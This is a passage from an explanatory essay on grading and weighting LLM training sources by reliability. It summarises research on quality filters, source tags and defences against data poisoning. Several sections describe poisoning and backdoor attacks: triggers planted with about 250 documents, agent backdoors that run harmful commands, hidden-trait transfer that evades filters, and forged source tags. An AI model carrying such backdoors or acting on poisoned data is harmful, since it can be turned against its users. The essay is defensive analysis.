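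Negative weights don't work either. Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one only if the question is yes-or-no. If a document says Copenhagen is the capital of France, knowing that this is false still leaves every other city as a possible answer. A negative weight would also reward the model for predicting the whole document badly, including its spelling and grammar, and training could keep lowering the total loss without limit by making the document ever less likely.

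Finally, models learn much more from a document than its factual claims. A site whose facts are right half the time would get a weight of 0 in a vote, but its pages might still be good examples of Portuguese. For these reasons, developers have to find training weights by experiment, usually by training small models on differently weighted data and testing the results.

### Learning the weights of sources

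Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, start from a small set of examples that the developer trusts. They compare each source with it by looking for a model that does well on one and badly on the other. The largest gap in average loss that any model shows is the source's discrepancy, dᵢ. They then choose the weights that minimise

α₁d₁ + … + α_N d_N + λ√(α₁²/m₁ + … + α_N²/m_N),

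where N is the number of sources, αᵢ is source i's share of the total weight, mᵢ is the number of items it supplied, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is small when sources that resemble the trusted set get most of the weight. The square root equals one divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so the second part penalises relying on too little data. A very large λ weights sources by size alone, and a λ of 0 gives all the weight to the closest source. The program picks λ by testing several values on the trusted data.

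One test of this method used customer reviews of 957 Amazon products. A program had to decide whether each review was positive. For each product, it had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. With this method, it misclassified 28.9 per cent of test reviews, compared with 30.1 per cent when it used only the trusted reviews and 31.2 per cent when it gave all the reviews equal weight.

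The gains were clearer when the researchers corrupted whole sources. They divided animal photographs among 59 sources and a trusted set, and ran 510 comparisons with different kinds of damage. When 50 sources were corrupt, their method did significantly better than equal weighting in 468 comparisons and better than the trusted set alone in 442. When all 59 were corrupt, it did about as well as the trusted set alone, which is the best that could be expected.

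But a source can differ from the trusted set without being unreliable. In another of their experiments, the target was book reviews, and the less useful sources were reviews of products such as USB drives. Those reviews were less useful because they were about something else, not because anything was wrong with them. A developer whose trusted set consisted of news articles might give an excellent chemistry site a low weight for the same reason.

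Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, do without a trusted set. Their method, Loss Adapted Plasticity, exploits the tendency of neural networks to learn regular patterns before they memorise errors. Early in training, a source with many wrong labels therefore has a higher loss than the others. The program keeps a count C for each source, adding 1 when the source's recent loss is well above that of the others and otherwise subtracting 1, but never going below 0. The source's weight is

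1 − tanh²(0.005δC),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 and δ controls how fast the penalty grows. With δ = 1, a count of 100 gives a weight of 0.79, a count of 200 gives 0.42 and a count of 400 gives 0.07. A source can recover if its loss comes down.

In a test on film reviews where four of ten sources had random labels, the method raised accuracy from 65 to 72 per cent. On small photographs with flipped labels, it raised accuracy from 52 to 63 per cent. It made no real difference when no source was faulty, and it can't help when errors are spread evenly over all the sources, since no source then stands out.

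Capstick and colleagues warn that apparent noise may come from minority groups in the data. This warning matters even more for text. A model that has seen little Welsh will predict it badly, so a careful Welsh newspaper could reach the same count as a site full of mistakes. A fluent falsehood, however, may be easy to predict. Most websites also supply too few pages to compare their losses reliably.

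### How well ANML's grades worked

*ANML* also uses information from outside the data. Zahn and colleagues tested its four factors (agreement with neighbours q, validation v, reputation r and freshness T) on chemical measurements of 178 wines after mislabelling 30 per cent of the training examples.

| How the samples were weighted | Test error |
|---|---|
| Equally | 26.0% |
| q | 12.4% |
| q × v | 7.6% |
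| q × v × r | 4.6% |
| q × v × r × T | 5.5% |

Reputation and validation helped a lot. Freshness hurt slightly because the wine data had no meaningful dates. But the researchers simulated the reputation and validation scores. They knew which labels they had spoiled and generated mostly lower scores for those samples. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate grades would help if somebody could produce them.

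When the scores for v and r were random, multiplying them by q raised the error by 85 per cent compared with using q alone. The scores helped only once their correlation with the true quality reached about 0.5. Zahn and colleagues therefore recommend averaging q with the outside scores instead of multiplying. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging cut the error by 45 per cent, and with random scores it raised the error by only 5 per cent. But the recommended version still multiplies v by r first, so it doesn't distinguish an A5 from an E1.

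Results on larger datasets varied. The error fell from 27.3 to 7.8 per cent on images of handwritten digits, but only from 29.3 to 28.8 per cent on a forestry dataset and from 18.9 to 17.3 per cent on census records. The largest of these datasets had 32,561 samples, and all the models were small networks, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a language model trained on billions of documents.

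Two of the paper's claims go too far. The abstract reports that the best 20 per cent of the data beat all of it "uniformly weighted", but the experiment compared it with weighting by q alone. The paper also claims that a cautious version never does worse than the best available alternative. But when the outside scores look unreliable, that version falls back on q alone, which did worse than no weighting on the forestry data (34.1 per cent error against 29.3).

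Zahn and colleagues found that judging whole contributors improved results more than judging each sample separately, especially when the wrong labels were subtle. They tested ten contributors, 40 per cent of them malicious. For obvious errors, judging samples improved results by 57.5 per cent and judging contributors by 74.3 per cent. For subtle errors, the figures were 16.7 and 87.8 per cent. The paper's examples of subtle errors include mistaking cats for dogs, although the dataset contains handwritten digits. If the result holds up elsewhere, it is a strong argument for the letter grade, since many doubtful items from the same contributor form a pattern that a single item can't show.

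### What developers' filters measure

Developers of language models already filter their training data heavily, mostly with quality classifiers, small programs that score each page on its text. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, is typical. A large language model first scores sample pages for educational value, usually from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to imitate those scores (*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, 2026). The developers of another dataset, DCLM, used a simpler method. They trained their classifier to tell examples of instructions and answers from ordinary web pages (*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, 2025).

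These scores measure how useful a page is for training, and a false page can be useful. They can also depend on style, much as an intelligence officer might mistakenly trust a report because it is well typed. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to pass the filter.

*DataMan* comes closer to grading truth, since accuracy is one of its 14 ratings. But a small language model assigns those ratings, after training on 35,700 documents that GPT-4 had rated. It rates accuracy from the document alone, so it can probably detect an obviously false claim but not a wrong dose that looks plausible. The ratings work well as a guide to usefulness, since a model trained on documents with the top overall rating beat one trained on 50 per cent more text chosen at random.

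*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such filters improve models mainly by removing bad text, not because the remaining pages resemble the high-quality examples. The filters are better at identifying text that would be graded E under the code than text that would be graded A.

Developers also decide how much text to take from each broad domain, such as books, code or encyclopaedias. DoReMi, a method from 2023, first trains small models, then gives more weight to the domains where they still have much to learn. Later methods use other signals, such as how each domain's text changes the model. These methods give a source a high weight when more of its text would improve the model's predictions, whether or not the text is true.

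The source matters when developers choose examples to train a classifier. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on a family of small models, describes using educational materials, curated web data, textbook-style text written by models and other selected sets as good examples, and raw data from various sources as bad ones. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, reports labelling entire web collections as low-quality because nobody had curated them. In effect, this treats an F (reliability cannot be judged) as an E (unreliable). Some of those unchecked pages must be excellent, and the classifier learns to give similar pages lower scores. Once trained, it scores each new page by its wording and does not use the source's grade.

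### The case against strict grading

Strict filters remove a great deal of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied common filters to a sample of Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). A filter for English kept 28.2 per cent of the text, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1 per cent. One standard filter requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with", so it discards text in most other languages without assessing it.

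Even a filter designed for several languages can leave some of them short of text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes training models on the best-scoring text in several languages, in most cases using each piece of text at most twice. But the top 10 per cent of the Arabic text was so small that the researchers had to repeat it ten times.

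There is less evidence about dialects and viewpoints, but filtering could remove them. A classifier that prefers encyclopaedic prose will give a forum in Jamaican Patois a low score. Grading sources by their record has the same effect. If a developer accepts only sources graded A to C, it excludes a village website that nobody has checked along with the known fabricators. A partial remedy is to select the best pages within each language, ranking Arabic pages only against other Arabic pages, and to set a minimum share for each language. *DataMan* does something similar for sources and subject areas when it selects documents.

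A deeper objection is that bad text may help. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. A model of that size even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

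This mostly concerns the future. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection without a filter would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. A developer with less computing power than that still has to choose what to leave out.

Mohri and colleagues also make an exception for false statements. A large model can learn to ignore gibberish, but one that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will probably learn the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare, because pages supporting the right answers to a set of exam questions outnumbered pages contradicting them by more than ten to one. But exam questions are a favourable test, because so many people have written about the answers. The ratio could be much worse in the data voids where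 the Pravda network's stories turn up. If Mohri and colleagues are right, filters for untidy text will become less valuable as computing grows, but checks on truth will not.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for including offensive text in training data. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on a clean web dataset, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The added text made the model more offensive at first, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of offensiveness, which made the behaviour easier to suppress afterwards. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one test (lower is better). Steering means adjusting the model's internal signals while it writes, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

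| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The benefit peaked at around 10 per cent. It was also tiny with ordinary fine-tuning, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting normal text. A model released without further treatment would just be more offensive.

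Extending this result to false claims would be a mistake. Abuse is usually recognisable from its wording, so a model can learn to identify and avoid it. A page that gives the wrong dose of a painkiller looks just like one that gives the right dose, so the text would not help the model learn to separate them.

Li and colleagues' experiment is also a better argument against deleting low-graded text than against grading it, because they could hold the 4chan text at 10 per cent only by knowing which text came from 4chan. A developer who takes both studies seriously would delete documents when there is evidence that their claims are false, but would not treat a missing record as such evidence. For the remaining doubtful text, they could test different weights on small models, or keep the text and label it with its source.

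## Showing the model the source of each document

A source tag is text attached to a training document that gives its origin or grade. A developer who tags doubtful text doesn't have to decide in advance how much weight to give it, because the model may learn how much weight each tag deserves. Researchers have claimed that tagging makes a model train faster, store more of what good sources contain, and more readily answer other questions as though those sources' statements were true. The third claim matters most for grading, but the evidence for it comes from small, artificial experiments.

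### How a tag enters training

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, which adds a line with the source page's domain name before each training document. The line is part of the model's input, but the loss covers only the document's text, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain name. The last tenth of training leaves out the domain names to prepare the model for text without them.

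A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps explain why a missing tag matters. If f stands for the source, a model without a tag has to predict the next word from

p(word | text so far) = Σ p(word | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far),

where the sum runs over all the possible sources. A tag tells the model what f is. Without one, the model has to guess f from the text.

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the training text gives a drug's dose as 500 mg and the rest gives 50 mg. Suppose two thirds of that text comes from pages tagged A, of which 95 per cent give 500 mg, and one third from pages tagged E, of which 20 per cent do. The model can learn to give 500 mg a probability of 0.95 after an A tag and 0.20 after an E tag. If a user then asks about the dose without a tag, and the question gives no hint of a source, the probability of 500 mg is 0.70, the same as without tags in training.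 If the question reads like an A page, and the model assigns a 90 per cent chance to A, the probability rises to 0.88. If it reads like an E page, and the model assigns only a 30 per cent chance to A, the probability falls to 0.43.

The model therefore still contains the wrong dose, and the developer may need to supply a good source's tag when the model is used to keep it from giving that dose. Gao and colleagues tried supplying tags to a model with 1.6 billion parameters. On a test of common sense, it got 54.7 per cent right with no tag, 53.6 per cent with the domain of the forum 4chan and 60.9 per cent with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Invented domain names containing suitable words also helped.

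A model trained only on tagged text can do badly when the tag is missing. Gao and colleagues tested such a model without tags, and it averaged 50.3 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for a model trained normally. Leaving the tags out of the last tenth of training raised the average to 56.7 per cent.

Some untagged training may not be enough if the prompt is very short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) trained models on artificial languages. Five choices among grammar rules determined what each sentence could look like, and tags revealed some or all of those choices for half of the training sentences. The models then completed new sentences without tags. The table shows how often the results were grammatical.

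| Symbols in the prompt | No tags in training | Tags for three choices | Tags for all five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed tags were worse than the model trained without tags at working out the rules from a few symbols. Given more symbols, they caught up, and some did slightly better. Real text is more varied than these languages, but chatbots might have the same problem, since many users type short questions and none add a source tag.

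### Faster training

Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens with tags. Its average score of 56.7 per cent matched that of a model trained without tags on 240 billion tokens, so it needed a third less data. Tags also improved models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

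Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, perhaps because they used different data and testing software. But they did get a gain when they instead used full web addresses as tags and left a random tenth of the text untagged throughout training. Their model matched a normal model trained on 100 billion tokens after training on only 60 billion. The benefit appeared when each test prompt included five solved examples. With no examples, the average score was 46.9 per cent with tags and 46.7 per cent without, which fits the finding that tags help more with longer prompts.

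*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same set-up, tested more detailed tags. The table combines both studies' results for prompts with five examples. The quality scores rate a page's educational value.

| Tag placed before the text | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, in whole points | 46.6% |
| Quality score, in tenths of a point | 47.3% |
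| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3% |
| Web address and whole-point quality score | 46.1% |

Only detailed tags helped. The whole-point quality scores in the dataset had just three values, and the Admiralty Code's six letters are not much finer, so tagging each page with a letter alone would probably not speed up training. Adding a letter to the web address might not help either. Combining the address with the whole-point score did worse than using no tag, and combining it with the finer score gave an early advantage that faded as training went on.

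These gains don't show that the model learns which sources are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7 per cent, and short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6 per cent. Apparently the tag only had to show which documents belonged together. A web address can also reveal the subject of the page, which makes the text easier to predict whether or not it is true.

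Tags are more clearly useful when the right answer depends on where a text was published. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that, for news text from different places, keeping source information in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying it when the model is used. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, which can identify both the country and the outlet.

### Storing more from good sources

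Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model stores. They wrote biographies of invented people, with random birthdays, employers and other details, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. Versions of GPT-2, an early language model, stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

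They then drew seven eighths of the training text from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored as little as a twentieth as much useful knowledge. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. Longer training recovered most of the loss, but even after 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored less than it had after 100 exposures without junk.

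Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so the model in the example would store about 50 million bits. With the token and 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. The model had no explicit information that the token marked useful text, so it must have learned this from the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as Wikipedia's and expect that tagging every web page with its domain would have a similar effect. That is plausible, but their experiment was much simpler than the web, where a single domain may contain both useful text and junk. In the experiment, one tag covered all the useful text and none of the junk, as if someone had already graded every document correctly.

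The junk also wasn't false. The only difference between it and the useful text was that its facts hardly ever recurred. When the junk repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a tag. The experiment shows that a tag can help a model store facts that recur. A false story copied across 150 websites recurs too, so a tag might help the model remember it just as well.

### Believing good sources more

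Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of belief in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with random aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz", and a question about her would read "What did xyz do?" Separate training items, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters, so neither tag had a meaning before training.

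They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

| Tag | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Definitions that fit the questions and answers | New definitions, with no questions or answers |
| Unreliable | Definitions that contradict the questions and answers | New definitions, with no questions or answers |
| Never seen before | Not used | New definitions, with no questions or answers |

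In the first stage, for example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, nothing contradicted any of the definitions, and the tag was the only clue to whether a definition could be trusted.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different random strings, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when it answered questions.

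When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the never-seen tag than on those with the reliable one. In Admiralty Code terms, an F source had more influence than an A source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure of the cause. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that would explain only why the never-seen tag beat the unreliable one. When they mixed the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the never-seen one. Pretraining is more like the mixed version, since documents from known and unknown sources arrive together, but it still isn't safe to assume that a model will treat an unfamiliar source with caution.

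The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Larger models may have learned more of the facts needed to identify wrong definitions, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

The researchers also varied the accuracy of the tags. The tag made no difference when half of the definitions under each tag were true, but its effect grew as the tags became more accurate. At 95 per cent accuracy, the model adopted the false definitions under the reliable tag more than the true definitions under the unreliable one, even though its training included questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions. The tag outweighed the evidence about the definitions themselves, much as army officers let the letter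 for a source's reliability influence the digit they gave for the credibility of its information.

The way training adjusts the model may explain this. After the first stage, an adjustment that made the model better at predicting a definition with the reliable tag also tended to improve its answers about that alias. This happened less with the unreliable tag. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a higher-level explanation, which is that the model infers each source's reliability because that would account for the answers in its training data. Both explanations could be right.

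Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, got a similar result with the much larger GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). They fine-tuned it on conflicting claims from two named news sources, and it learned to give the more reliable source's answer. They also tried to get the model to act on the reliable source's description instead of just repeating it, but their early results were inconclusive.

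A model may learn to trust a source because other documents agree with it, whether or not it is accurate. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model favoured the newspaper-style facts 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then attributed the conflicting versions to two groups of invented newspapers and, for some people, added unattributed biographies that supported one group. If that group had most of the support, the model also favoured it on other people, who had no added biographies. With nine supporting biographies for every opposing one, the researchers reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style.

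Copied corroboration is a problem here too, because a network of websites that repeat one another could make most of the training data seem to agree with a source. The model might then trust that source on new subjects. Removing copies before training would reduce this risk. Li and colleagues tested the effect only in fine-tuning, so its size in pretraining is unknown.

Developers also can't find out which source a model believes by asking it which source is better. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes tests in which models saw the records of different sources in a prompt. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but swapping the records changed their final answers by at most 4 percentage points. Some other models recognised the better source equally well and relied on it much more. These tests concerned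 prompts, not training, but they show that a model can recognise a reliable source and still rely on it little.

### Forged and outdated tags

A tag that makes a model trust good sources more could also make it trust an attacker who obtains that tag. The easiest way to forge a tag is to copy its format. MeCo's tags are ordinary text, so an attacker could put a line naming Wikipedia at the top of their own page, and the model might read it as a second tag. Fan and colleagues enclose their tags in special markers, which are harder to forge if the developer's software prevents page text from producing them. Even then, an attacker can imitate a good source's style. *Steerable by Design* points out that a few sentences that sound like the forum Reddit can lead a model to continue as if it were on Reddit. It proposes delivering source information through a separate channel that the model can read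 but the text cannot alter.

A separate channel doesn't help when the developer attaches the wrong tag. A stranger's post on a respected website will carry that site's genuine tag, and the new owner of an expired domain will inherit a tag that the model learned to treat as reliable from the old owner's work. The developer could give the domain a new tag, just as it would reset the grade to F, but the result with the never-seen tag suggests that this may not make the model discount the new owner's documents.

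No one seems to have published a test of forged or outdated tags in pretraining. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues with tags that were 95 per cent accurate, in which the model learned false definitions better when they carried the reliable tag. In their second stage, the aliases were random and nothing contradicted the definitions, so the model had no information about whether they were true and would presumably have learned false ones just as readily.

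A developer could test this by training four small models on the same invented false statements. The statements would carry a trusted domain's tag in the first model's training data, a distrusted domain's tag in the second's, a new tag in the third's and no tag in the fourth's. If the model trained with the trusted tag repeated the statements much more often than the others, one wrong grade could do a lot of damage. The test should also include some true statements that contradict the false ones, because real training data would usually contain documents that contradict an encyclopaedia article's errors.

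## Grades as a defence against poisoned data

An attacker can study a grading scheme and plan around it, so grades that make a model more accurate on average may still fail to stop data poisoning. How much the grades help depends partly on how many documents the attacker needs to poison the model.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset was. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be a million documents in a dataset of a billion.

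Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models much more clean text. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

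Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They note that they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They also note that they tried only a few simple behaviours, and that a more complicated one might take more documents.

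Later work supports both cautions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. The backdoor survived clean training after pretraining, but its success depended heavily on the amount of poison. In one set of runs with a 4-billion-parameter model and a rare trigger, roughly 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1 per cent of the text) led the attack to work at least once in 32 tries on 20.0 per cent of the test prompts. That share fell to 0.8 per cent with a tenth as much poison and was 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents. The difference between the two lower figures is probably noise.

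The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that slanted opinions, such as a preference for one carmaker over another, faded more in the larger of two models. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text raised that preference by about 19 percentage points in both models, which had 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smaller model kept 7.4 points of the increase and the larger one kept 2.6. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining. The figure of 250 is therefore a reasonable planning number only for a simple backdoor.

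### What a lower training weight does

If the figure does carry over, and a developer samples documents from ungraded sources at one tenth of the normal rate, an attacker has to place about 2,500 documents for the model to be trained on 250.

| How the developer treats the source | Documents needed for the model to see 250 |
|---|---|
| Shows each document three times | 84 |
| Shows each document once | 250 |
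| Samples one document in ten | 2,500 |
| Samples one document in a hundred | 25,000 |
| Excludes the source | No number is enough |

The first row assumes that a repeated document does as much harm as a new one, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. If it does, an attacker gains a lot from a good grade, because repeating trusted documents makes the attack easier.

Having to place ten times as many documents won't stop a determined attacker. Software can write 2,500 pages in an afternoon, and the Pravda network published about 10,000 articles a day in 2024. But it would stop an attacker who had read about the 250 documents and placed only that many, because the model would train on about 25, well below the 100 that failed. Lower weights may also work better against complicated backdoors. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to a tenth, the attack's success rate fell by much more than a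 factor of ten, though that was a single run.

Most of what an attacker publishes never reaches a training set. Graf and colleagues studied comments that strangers can leave on other people's web pages. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. In a simulation, about 72 per cent of the comments they inserted survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters of one open dataset. Multiplying these rates gives each page a chance of about 0.13 per cent of getting an inserted comment into the dataset. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset, or 1.9 million if the developer sampled only a tenth of those pages.

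Searching for the poisoned documents directly could leave a developer with more flagged documents than any team could read. Suppose a detector catches every poisoned document but also flags 1 per cent of clean ones. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, it flags ten million clean ones, and only one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned.

However, the developer could delete all ten million without reading them. That would lose 1 per cent of the data, much less than ordinary quality filters remove. The harder problem is that real detectors miss some poisoned documents. To bring 250 poisoned documents below 100, a detector has to catch more than 60 per cent of them. If the attacker places 2,500, it has to catch more than 96 per cent.

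Grades can make the search smaller. If sources with good records supply 90 per cent of the documents, and the attacker can't get into those sources, the detector has to examine only 100 million documents and raises a million false alarms. That is still far too many for people to read, but with fewer documents to examine, the developer could use a slower and more careful detector.

### What the digit can catch

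The digit is most useful against false claims on subjects that experts have already written up, such as medicine. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The researchers compared the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. The comparison caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful.

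Alber and colleagues used the graph to screen the model's output. A developer could screen training documents in the same way, but would probably get many more false alarms for each real find, because dangerous medical claims are rare in a web crawl. The developer also couldn't use the graph to check a claim about a drug too new to be in it, so the correct digit for that claim would be 6.

Other poison makes no claim that anyone could check. A page of gibberish is one example, although a quality filter may well remove it. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

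Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing. They stated a made-up rule about software that nobody else had written about, so no other source contradicted it. The attacker had created a data void by inventing the subject. Under the Admiralty Code, such a rule would get a 4, but a program that mistook the attacker's documents for independent sources would raise it to a 1.

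Reference works can be poisoned too. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, points out that human analysts and AI systems both learn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, so both may reason from the same corrupted material. A developer who checks claims against Wikipedia will confirm any falsehood an attacker has put there.

### Harmless items that change a model together

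A digit describes one item, but some training sets are harmful only as a whole. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, it sometimes became obsessed with cats too. A list such as "845, 778, 982" is neither true nor false, and a reader would see nothing about cats in it.

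Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. It nearly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which suggests that the teacher and the student have to be closely related. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

A set of true statements can also be harmful as training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. A news site could have a similar effect by accurately reporting every crime committed by one ethnic group and none committed by anyone else. Each report might deserve a grade of 1, but a model trained on them would get a badly distorted idea of who commits crimes.

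Draganov and colleagues' attack extends subliminal learning to realistic fine-tuning data. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour, for example, the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to thousands of everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the country or showed any visible liking for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one stating that 15°C is 59°F. Models trained on them still came to favour the United Kingdom, even when they belonged to a different model family from the teacher.

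The researchers tried eleven defences that alter or filter the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite. Models trained on clean answers hardly ever named it.

| Target | 10% of answers deleted at random | Filter that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
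| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filter in the third column was a language model that had a full description of the attack and its target. It flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, because each answer on its own showed almost no sign of the poisoning.

"Survived eleven defences" slightly overstates the result. One of the eleven was the random deletion in the table, included only for comparison. Paraphrasing cut the effect for Stalin by three quarters, and a classifier trained on examples of the poison eliminated it for Stalin in a smaller model. But that classifier was trained on the attacker's own targets, which a real defender would not know in advance, and it still failed on the other three.

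Unlike Souly and colleagues' attack, this one depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned items. Poisoning 2,000 answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This favours grading, because training weights change shares directly. If a doubtful supplier provides 40 per cent of a fine-tuning set and the developer gives its items a weight of 0.1, the supplier's share of the total weight falls to about 6 per cent.

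Their main experiments used a fully poisoned dataset. To repeat them, an attacker would have to supply most of a developer's fine-tuning data, and developers usually know who supplied that much. It is more useful to know which model wrote the data and on whose instructions, which developers can learn only from a provenance record.

### Testing each source's effect on the model

The letter lets a developer judge a source's items together. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) test data in a similar way. They group the training data by a fact about its origin, such as the sensor or user account it came from. For each group, they train one model with it and one without, and compare the two on trusted examples. If the model does better without the group, they remove the group.

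A group can do visible damage even when none of its items looks wrong. Grouping also saves work because this method retrains the model for each source, while an older one retrained it for each item.

The table shows average accuracy in one experiment on artificial data, in which each device supplied 50 items. The task had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

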